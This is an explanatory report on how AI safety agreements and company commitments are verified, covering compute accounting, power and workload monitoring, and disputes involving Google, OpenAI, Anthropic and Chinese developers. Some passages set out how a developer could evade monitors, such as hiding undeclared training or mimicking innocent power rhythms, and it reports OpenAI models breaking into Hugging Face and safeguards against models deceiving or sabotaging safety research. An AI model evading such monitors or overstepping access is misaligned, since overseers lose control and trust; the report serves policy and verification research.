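# False alarms, ambiguous evidence and disputed accusations in AI safety agreements

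## What counts as a false alarm in an AI safety agreement?

An AI safety agreement is a promise by states or companies to limit how they build or use artificial intelligence. States might agree to cap the computing power used for any one AI model, and companies might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. The parties will want to check on each other, because a side that holds back while its rival cheats may end up worse off than if it had never signed. Some of those checks will give wrong results. A false alarm is evidence that suggests a party is violating the agreement when it is in fact complying.

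The definition is simple but often hard to apply. Calling an alarm false requires knowing what the accused party did and what the rule required, both of which may be in dispute.

### What an agreement might limit, and whom it would bind

Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists rules that states might want. Some would require states to test frontier models regularly for risks to international security, or to build in safeguards before wide release. Another would require them to stop developing or deploying a model for as long as it poses unmanageable risks. Others would make developers disclose how much computation they used in training (the stage at which a model learns from data), or would restrict models specialised for military purposes.

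Such rules usually focus on computing hardware because inspectors can count chips, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not state the UN's own position, adds that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore start with where the chips are. They then ask how one state could confirm that another's known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size, and that the model the other state submits for testing is the real one.

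A ban on some line of research would be much harder to check. As Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a state can give a credible account of what a particular team does, but it can hardly show that no team anywhere is doing the forbidden work.

A treaty would bind states, which would then have to control the companies on their territory. Companies can also bind themselves by publishing safety commitments, but Baker and colleagues note that leading developers have in some cases fallen short of theirs.

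As of early December 2026, the United States and China had announced no binding limit on frontier AI. The closest they had come was an agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on November 19, that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no limit on training or releasing models. The news aggregator BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), also reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" but didn't say what they were. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. There has therefore been no false alarm under a frontier AI treaty to study, and most of the evidence on how one might be handled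 comes from theory, arms control and the record of company commitments.

### The four outcomes of a check

Harack and colleagues define verification as every means that states in an agreement have of judging whether the others are complying. The verifier is the side that checks, which could be another government, an international body or some other third party. The inspected party is the side being checked. The technical literature often calls it the "prover", a term from computer security. In a treaty between two rivals, each side would normally be both verifier and inspected party.

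Any single check has four possible outcomes:

| | The inspected party is complying | The inspected party is violating |
|---|---|---|
| The check raises an alarm | False alarm | True alarm |
| The check raises no alarm | Correct clearance | Missed violation |

The verifier sees only whether there was an alarm, and has to infer whether there was a violation. Evidence is ambiguous when either a violation or something innocent could have produced it.

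Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement forbids any training run of more than 5 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Its owner declares what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of them, and the verifier confirms it. Comparing the computation a developer declares with what its chips could have done is called compute accounting. Here it leaves 300,000 chip-hours unexplained, far too few for a forbidden run. But an owner with twenty such sites would have 6 million unexplained chip-hours in total, enough for a violation if one training run can be spread over many sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic working assumption that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency.

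An innocent explanation is just as easy to give. Chips break, and chips waiting for repair do no work to declare. The gap at each site is about 4% of capacity, and if the verifier's instruments are accurate only to within 5%, there may be no gap at all. Baker and colleagues note that verification methods often rely on random samples and approximations, which may make it hard to tell a small violation from statistical noise. A verifier who pursues every 4% gap will accuse many honest operators, but ignoring them all leaves room for a forbidden run. How many alarms turn out false under a given policy depends on error rates and on how common cheating is.

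Both errors do harm, though the harm from a missed violation is more obvious, since a rival's secret project may be what the agreement was meant to prevent. A false alarm undermines one of the purposes that Harack and colleagues list for verification. Besides detecting and deterring violations, verification should let a compliant party demonstrate its compliance in an open and continuing way. Correct clearance is therefore something the inspected party gets in return for accepting inspection, and a compliant party that is accused anyway has accepted the intrusion without getting that benefit.

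An alarm can be false even when every instrument worked perfectly. For example, a power meter might correctly record a surge in electricity use that raises suspicion of a violation, when the surge came from a weather simulation.

Whether an alarm is true or false also depends on whether someone broke the rule, not on whether they created the danger the rule is meant to reduce. Baker and colleagues stress that a state could verify that a model's training stayed below a set number of operations and still not know whether that limit addresses the risk that prompted it. If a developer builds a frightening system with less computation than the limit allows, accusing it of breaking the limit would be a false alarm, even though the accuser might have good reason to worry.

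### What can be in doubt

People who dispute an accusation may be disputing quite different things, and it helps to know which.

Often the doubt is about what happened. A data centre draws more power than its declared work should need, and nobody outside can tell whether its chips were training a secret model or its cooling system was failing. More access can in principle settle this. The difficulty is that an innocent party usually has to prove a negative, and Harack and colleagues describe how lopsided that is: a state can show that it has some AI capability by using it, while showing that it lacks the capability takes a great deal of evidence of various kinds. Computing power is a partial exception. The stock of known chips is finite, so every chip-hour that the owner accounts for leaves less room for hidden work. (Chips that nobody knows about are another matter.)

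The parties can also agree on every fact and disagree about what the rule means. Suppose a treaty caps the computation for "training" a model, and a developer stays under the cap in the main run but goes over it with further training afterwards. Whether that is a violation depends on how the treaty defines "training". The Shenzhen understanding already has this problem. In the interview that AsiaOne reported, Bessent described it as covering "any military decisions" made by AI, and in the same sentence said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An AI system that jams a drone's radio signal on its own initiative would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. More inspection cannot settle such a dispute,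 because there is no fact about whether an alarm is false until the parties agree on what the rule means.

Inspectors may also be unsure who is responsible for a violation. They might find a forbidden training run on rented chips in a third country, paid for through a shell company, and be unable to say whether the customer was a government, a private developer or a criminal group. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity abroad to get around some kinds of hardware checks. Harack and colleagues use cyber attacks as an example of how weak attribution undermines deterrence. Victims generally cannot tell reliably who attacked them, so the threat of punishment loses its force and attacks are widespread. The drafters of a treaty between states also have to decide whether a government is legally responsible for a company that it failed to stop.

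A breach can also be unintentional. A laboratory might exceed a computation cap by 3% because a training run crashed, the engineers restarted it, and nobody counted the lost work. An alarm in that case would be true, because an accidental breach is still a breach, but an accompanying accusation of cheating could be false. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that are solely about intentions from their study, because verification can cover only what others can in principle observe. That seems right as a guide to writing rules, but intent still matters, because the other parties will respond very differently to a mistake and to deliberate cheating, and will have to guess which it was from the same external evidence.

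### From anomaly to response

An accusation usually develops in steps. A reasonable sequence is an anomaly, a private question, an explanation, an investigation, a finding and then a response. A mistake at any step carries over into the next. The twenty data centres with small gaps can serve as an example.

An anomaly is an observation that something does not fit. It is easy to miss when small violations are spread across several sites, because an inspector who looks at one site sees nothing worth reporting. Baker and colleagues mention that such violations can add up even when each would pass on its own. A verifier can also make the opposite mistake of looking for patterns in noise, and one who already distrusts the other side will probably find some.

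Next the verifier asks about it, preferably in private. Arms-control treaties have used consultative commissions for this, which are standing bodies where the parties raise compliance questions privately. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. A precise question can reveal how the verifier came to ask it. If the tip came from national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence), the verifier may prefer to ask a vague question, and will get a vague answer. A leak can do more damage, because a government that would have quietly corrected a mistake then has to defend it in public.

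The inspected party, the owner of the data centres, then says that the missing chips were under repair. This may be true, but the maintenance records that would prove it may also show how a military computing cluster works. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance can make a state less secure. The quality of an explanation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because honest parties will sometimes give thin explanations, while a violator who has had months to prepare may give a detailed and persuasive one.

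If the explanation does not satisfy the verifier, the verifier investigates. It might ask for documents, interview staff or demand a challenge inspection, an on-site visit at short notice because of a specific suspicion. The inspected party may refuse. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers could presume from a refusal that the party has something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a procedural violation. The case of Iraq is a reason to prefer the procedural rule. According to research cited by Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose how the security apparatus worked, and foreign powers could then use that information to attack the regime. Such obstruction breaches the duty to cooperate, but it is poor evidence about weapons. A procedural rule lets the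 verifier penalise a refusal without having to determine the reason for it.

Delay at this stage is also a risk. The large-scale projects that Baker and colleagues consider use thousands of chips for several months, so a year-long inquiry could reach the right answer long after the forbidden model has been built.

A finding of breach is a formal decision that a party has violated the agreement. Whoever makes it needs a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be, and a burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the agreement specifies neither, the decision-makers will rely on what they already believed about the accused. Who decides also matters. In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. This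 keeps inspectors out of decisions about punishment, but it also means that a sound technical judgment can have no effect because the states that receive it do not want to act.

Responses to an alleged violation can range from asking the party to fix the problem to leaving the agreement. Under treaty law, the other parties may suspend or end a treaty in response to a violation only if it is serious enough to count as a material breach. A harsh response to a false alarm punishes a party that did nothing wrong and gives it a reason to quit. If the alarm was true and the response is weak, the other parties learn that cheating carries little penalty.

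Some proposed technology would remove most of these steps. Baker and colleagues discuss AI hardware that blocks forbidden computations outright, so the same device would check compliance and enforce it. A mistaken reading would then shut down lawful work before anyone could ask about it privately or hear an explanation. They urge caution with any tool that both verifies and enforces, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action before it takes effect.

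## What happens now when an AI developer is accused of breaking a safety commitment?

No frontier AI treaty is in force, so the closest parallel to a disputed treaty breach is an accusation that an AI company has broken or bent its own safety promises. Three such disputes from 2025 and 2026, involving Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have enough of a public record to trace from the promise to the outcome.

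### Google's late safety report

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises to governments. In Commitment I they promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In Commitment VIII they promised to explain "how, if at all," outside parties such as governments help assess those risks.

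Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the activist group PauseAI, gives a timeline of what followed. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told a reporter that there was no card because the release was "experimental", although anyone could use the model for free. On 9 April Google did not answer when asked directly whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had examined it. On 16 April Google rereleased essentially the same model as a "preview" and published a card that didn't mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google updated the card to mention "third party external testers" but didn't name them.

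In April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed Google had broken the Seoul promises and others it made at a White House meeting in 2023. Fortune also reported that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would come with the final version of the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, of violating the commitments (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling them and that its models undergo checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers".

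The charge under Commitment I is weak on the wording. The companies promised to assess risks before release, which Google said it had done internally, and the passage that PauseAI quotes sets no date for publishing the results. PauseAI seems to accept this, since it claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of that commitment. Its charge under Commitment VIII is stronger, because Google spent months not saying whether any government had been involved. But that promise has no deadline either. When Google DeepMind named the British institute in August, it arguably supplied the missing explanation five months late. (The company also confirmed to TIME that the institute had no access before the release, though the words "as appropriate" in Commitment I arguably allow that.)

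Almost all the relevant facts were public, including when the model and its card came out and what the card left out. The two sides disputed whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment and how soon an explanation has to follow. Nobody had the authority to settle these questions, since PauseAI itself notes that no jurisdiction enforced the commitments. The lawmakers asked Google to set a specific timeline for future safety reports. This is probably the most useful part of their letter, because a date would have left much less to dispute.

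### OpenAI and the meaning of its own framework

California has since turned some company promises into legal duties. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophes. It also forbids them to make misleading statements about their compliance. The law covers companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Fortune (2026).

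OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels such as High and Critical, each with its own safeguards. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

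OpenAI had already published its answer in a note near the end of the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity required these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that the new model lacked this ability.

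Part of the dispute is about what the text means. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that it didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the text was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

Even under OpenAI's reading, there is a factual dispute over whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that proxy tests and its internal experts' judgment showed that it didn't. But the company admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

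The system card contains evidence for both sides. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard tasks over tens of hours. But when Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on multi-stage cyber operations, it solved none of the challenges. Because OpenAI had not defined a threshold, an outsider can't tell whether the model crossed it.

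OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but applied the rating because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it took a lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the extra safeguards. If it had used the cautious rule for both, even its own reading of the framework would probably have required the safeguards, which it does not seem to have had. OpenAI conceded in the card that its monitoring of internal use, which did not operate in real time, would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks.

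OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. When Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office about the case, a representative said the office could not confirm or deny any investigation.

A similar argument arose after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical in cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI must have certain safeguards before continuing development. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed. Because OpenAI assigns the rating itself, Calvin had little choice but to put much of his case as questions, including whether the company disputed that the model was Critical.

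### Anthropic and the factor of two

The dispute over Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is milder because the outside evaluator did not accuse the company of breaking a promise. The evidence in this dispute was also the hardest to interpret.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", meant to mark when AI is greatly speeding up the development of better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI automation is the cause, rather than, say, more computing power.

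In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the overall speed-up could plausibly have been more than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

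Going by that figure, the public sentence was literally true but gave readers the wrong impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's wider study of Anthropic, which ran from August to late October, shows that the second decimal place means little. Most of the team concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa reports that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.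 Although the limit was a precise number, the measurement error was many times larger than the distance to it.

Readers can do little to check the judgment themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. Seeing everything would therefore have helped outsiders, though perhaps less than they might hope. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

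The terms of this kind of review are part of the problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic had the right to veto it entirely, though the company redacted nothing. METR got better terms for the November assessment. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and tell readers whether the findings depended on the missing material. This safeguard at least prevents a company from concealing its redactions.

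Such reviews can also lead to corrections without a public accusation. In May 2026 METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's previous risk report. The second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. This resembles how an arms-control body would try asking for an explanation privately before making an accusation, except that Anthropic agreed to the process voluntarily.

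Anthropic itself eventually settled whether it had met the threshold. In early November, it wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

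The words "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to accept that it had met the threshold without accepting that its August report was wrong. They also make the rule very hard for anyone else to apply, because outsiders can sometimes measure a company's progress, but only the company knows what it expects. If Anthropic had said in November that it expected no doubling, METR could have called that expectation unreasonable, but it could hardly have shown that Anthropic didn't hold it.

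Developers have an awkward incentive to measure and disclose less, because openness can expose them to criticism. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, credited the company with revealing a lot of information that it had no obligation to disclose, some of it alarming. Anthropic drew criticism over a factor of 1.97 because it had measured the speed-up, set a threshold and let outsiders look; without these steps, METR would have had nothing to dispute.

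### Who could rule on a complaint

In all three cases, the criticized company had written the promise, alone or with others, and then said what the promise meant. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites Steven Adler's complaint that AI companies should not grade their own homework, and adds that they also write the standards. The companies can revise those standards too. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. OpenAI said it would state its intended meaning in future versions of its framework.

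All of this can happen in good faith. Companies write safety frameworks about abilities that no model yet has, so some of the wording will turn out badly, and correcting it is sensible. But an interpretation that favours the company that wrote the rule, and first appears when the rule is about to become burdensome, deserves less weight than one published a year earlier. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. A similar presumption for safety frameworks would give companies a reason to find ambiguities early. It would also punish some honest drafting mistakes, and might push companies towards promising less.

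More inspection would have added little in Google's case, because the dates and documents were public. In OpenAI's case, it might have settled whether the safeguards existed, but not what the framework required. Inspection mattered most in Anthropic's case, but even evaluators with unusually good access could not agree on a single number.

California's Attorney General can now take large developers to court to seek civil penalties, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, and Nolan reports that these penalties could run into millions of dollars. In the Google dispute, the lawmakers could only publish a letter. The Seoul commitments themselves are still voluntary, but a company that broke a similar promise today could face a case in California if the promise was part of its published framework.

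The law still lets the company decide what to promise. Johnston said it requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. A court hearing the Codex case would have to start with OpenAI's own text, and might well conclude that an ambiguous sentence permitted what the company did. A complainant also may not learn whether anyone is investigating. This secrecy protects a company that turns out to be innocent, but it also means that an accusation can stay in the press for months without anyone confirming or dismissing it. OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025, but said in August 2026 that it should go further. Fortune quoted an expert who thought stricter rules might also help the company by hindering its competitors.

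METR can publish a judgment, but it cannot compel a company to provide evidence or impose a remedy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. A subpoena would give legislators the unredacted report, but the evidence would still have several plausible interpretations, and Congress has no agreed procedure for deciding whether a company has met its own threshold. Securities law may have more influence than it appears to, because a company that misleads investors in a share filing risks legal liability. That risk may be one reason Anthropic made its clearest statement about the threshold in its share filing.

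### Distillation and the US–China talks

When the accuser is a government, it can act on its own accusation even though there is no judge to rule on it. The United States has accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to build a powerful system more cheaply. No safety agreement covers the practice, but the dispute arose around the time of the talks that might produce one.

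On 22 July 2026 US officials accused Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Bessent warned of possible sanctions, and the Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese companies, including Moonshot, were illegally using advanced American chips. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026). On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

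In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The practice is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use it to build competing models. So the two governments could agree on what Moonshot did and still disagree about whether it was wrong. An accuser will also find it hard to persuade a foreign government that it has a duty to enforce a company's terms of service.

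Analysts told Reuters in July that the quarrel could derail AI safety talks planned for September. Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to its models in return. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought Chinese retaliation could prevent both the talks and a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for 24 September. He thought this would depend on how many companies the United States targeted and how severely it punished them.

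The talks continued, and both the September agreement on an incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding came after the accusations. The case is evidence that an accusation in one field can put cooperation in another at risk, but not that it usually ends that cooperation. Nobody can know how much further the talks might have gone without the accusations.

Some of the damage may come later, when the two sides discuss verification. To check an agreement on frontier models, inspectors might need to test a rival's best systems, and those tests would produce the kind of output that distillation uses. An American laboratory that believes Chinese competitors are already copying its models will want inspectors to see as little as possible. Although METR was not a competitor, Anthropic gave much the same reason for redacting METR's evidence.

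## Why is evidence about AI development so often ambiguous?

The companies in these disputes argued mostly about wording. Parties to a treaty that limits computation would also argue about measurements, because outsiders have no simple way to measure how many operations an AI chip has performed. A verifier has to estimate the number from indirect signs, such as how long the chip was active, how much electricity it used, or whether a second machine reproduces its declared results. All of these vary for reasons unrelated to cheating.

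### How an honest developer can appear to hide a training run

AI chips rarely reach their rated speed, partly because they spend time waiting for data. The share of the rated speed that a job achieves is its utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software, and is commonly about 50% for training. In one of their methods of compute accounting, the verifier counts the hours the chips were active and subtracts the hours the declared work should have taken at an assumed utilisation.

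Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 90 days. That is about 7.8 million seconds, so at full speed the chips could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer achieves 40% of this and truthfully declares 3.1 × 10²⁵. But the verifier assumes 50% utilisation and expects 3.9 × 10²⁵, so about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations look unaccounted for.

The apparent gap would be alarming under at least one draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and to require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The gap is nearly eight times the size of the smallest run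 they would ban, even though the developer has done nothing wrong.

A company can have many innocent reasons for reaching 40% utilisation instead of 50%. Each step of a large training run waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating processor or congested network link can hold up thousands of others. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites evidence that such faults cut throughput by tens of per cent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours. A company that serves the public may also accept low utilisation so that users get their answers quickly.

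The example is so sensitive because the limit is small compared with the cluster's capacity. At 40% utilisation, these chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. To notice three missing days out of 90, the verifier has to know the average utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points. A higher limit would allow a much larger error. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that a US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. The example cluster could not perform that many operations in 90 days even at full speed.

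Measuring utilisation more accurately narrows the gap. Baker and colleagues suggest starting from the utilisation that similar clusters have achieved on similar work, or from a theoretical model of the job, though they expect significant error may remain. An inspector could also watch the developer run a sample of the declared work. If true utilisation is 40%, a better estimate has the following effect.

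| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Operations that look unaccounted for | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 |
| 45% | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 |
| 42% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 |
| 41% | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 |

Alternatively, the parties could agree on a figure in advance. If they settle on 40%, the honest developer has nothing to explain, but a dishonest developer could hide work. If its engineers quietly improve the software until the chips reach 50%, it can finish the declared work in 72 days, use the other 18 for an undeclared run of up to 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and still have accounts that balance.

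Baker and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to keep the assumed figure high and help honest developers reach it, perhaps with compensation. This amounts to transferring technology, which rivals may not want to do. The other is to monitor the chips' physical behaviour as well, because a software change that raises utilisation might also alter their pattern of power use.

Even with an exact count of the operations chips perform, a treaty would have to specify whether it limits that number or the number the model strictly needs. The first number may be higher because training software often repeats a calculation when that is quicker than fetching the stored result from memory. A treaty could forbid this repetition, but Baker and colleagues warn that doing so would make training substantially less efficient.

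### What a power meter can and cannot show

Electricity use could help check these estimates, since every operation uses energy and data centres already meter their power. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a facility's total power use as only a coarse proxy for computation. That total includes cooling, networking equipment and ordinary processors, so the verifier has to estimate how much power each uses and subtract it, and each estimate adds error.

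Metering only the AI chips avoids the subtraction, but Baker and colleagues say it might require redesigning the servers to fit a device between each of thousands of chips and its power supply.

Even when a chip repeats the same kind of calculation, the energy it uses per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ran one kind of calculation on an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, and changed the input numbers. With the number format fixed, the energy per operation still varied by a factor of two, mainly because some values take less energy to multiply than others. With no declared work running, the chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending largely on what it had just been doing.

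Power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly, according to one study. In its worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work about as large as all the work the chip could have declared in that time. Further checks, such as rerunning the declared work, reduced this to a few per cent, but only under favourable assumptions about what a cheater would run. One of these checks requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which verifiers have no deployable way to observe. The study is about how much a cheater could hide, but variation in power use can also hurt an honest developer. If its data happen to take more energy to process, its chips will draw more power than the verifier's model predicts.

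### Innocent work that resembles training

A verifier may care more about what kind of work the chips did than how much. Many proposals restrict training but leave inference, the everyday use of a finished model, mostly unrestricted. AI chips also do non-AI work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Several tests published in 2026 measured how well a verifier could tell these kinds of work apart.

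Physical measurements of chips can identify ordinary workloads quite well. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on the power supply of a single chip and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their software sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use, from nine types of chip. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training samples.

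Rahman and Tajdari's software outputs a probability that a chip is training a model, and the 3% depends partly on how high the user decides that probability must be to raise an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to set a high one to avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training from the power use of a whole data centre. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which gives the power draw a regular rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods that contained no large run. But all the data came from a simulation, so the 1% holds for a real facility only if that facility behaves like the simulated one.

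This method detects the rhythm of training, but other workloads can produce a similar one, such as processing a large batch of requests overnight or running software that sends requests at fixed intervals. On a real A100, the researchers also found a slow pulse that came from the chip's own power management. They suggest keeping a list of known innocent rhythms for each facility, though an operator who knew the list could tune a secret training run to match one of them.

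Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. The monitor learned what permitted work on one chip looked like, without any examples of training, and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared work, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that period. The monitor raised no false alarms during the half hour of real work, but a test that short could not rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during such work.

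The monitor's accuracy also depended on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left out the recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such false alarms could occur without any cheating if inspectors failed to record one of the declared jobs. With a reference built from about four minutes of one day's work, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Other mistakes in the reference made it miss every hidden burst without raising any alarm on declared work, so the absence of alarms is not good evidence of compliance either.

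An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. In the tests, undeclared non-AI jobs set it off almost continuously. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

The owner of the chips can remove some of this ambiguity. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to other kinds of processors, or letting the verifier classify it from the code. The owner could also let inspectors see work that isn't sensitive. None of these options appeals to a government that uses AI chips for classified simulations.

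### Reruns that do not match

A verifier can rerun a sample of the declared work instead of measuring the chips. The rerun should reproduce the answer the developer reported, but the same model often gives different answers to the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next word.

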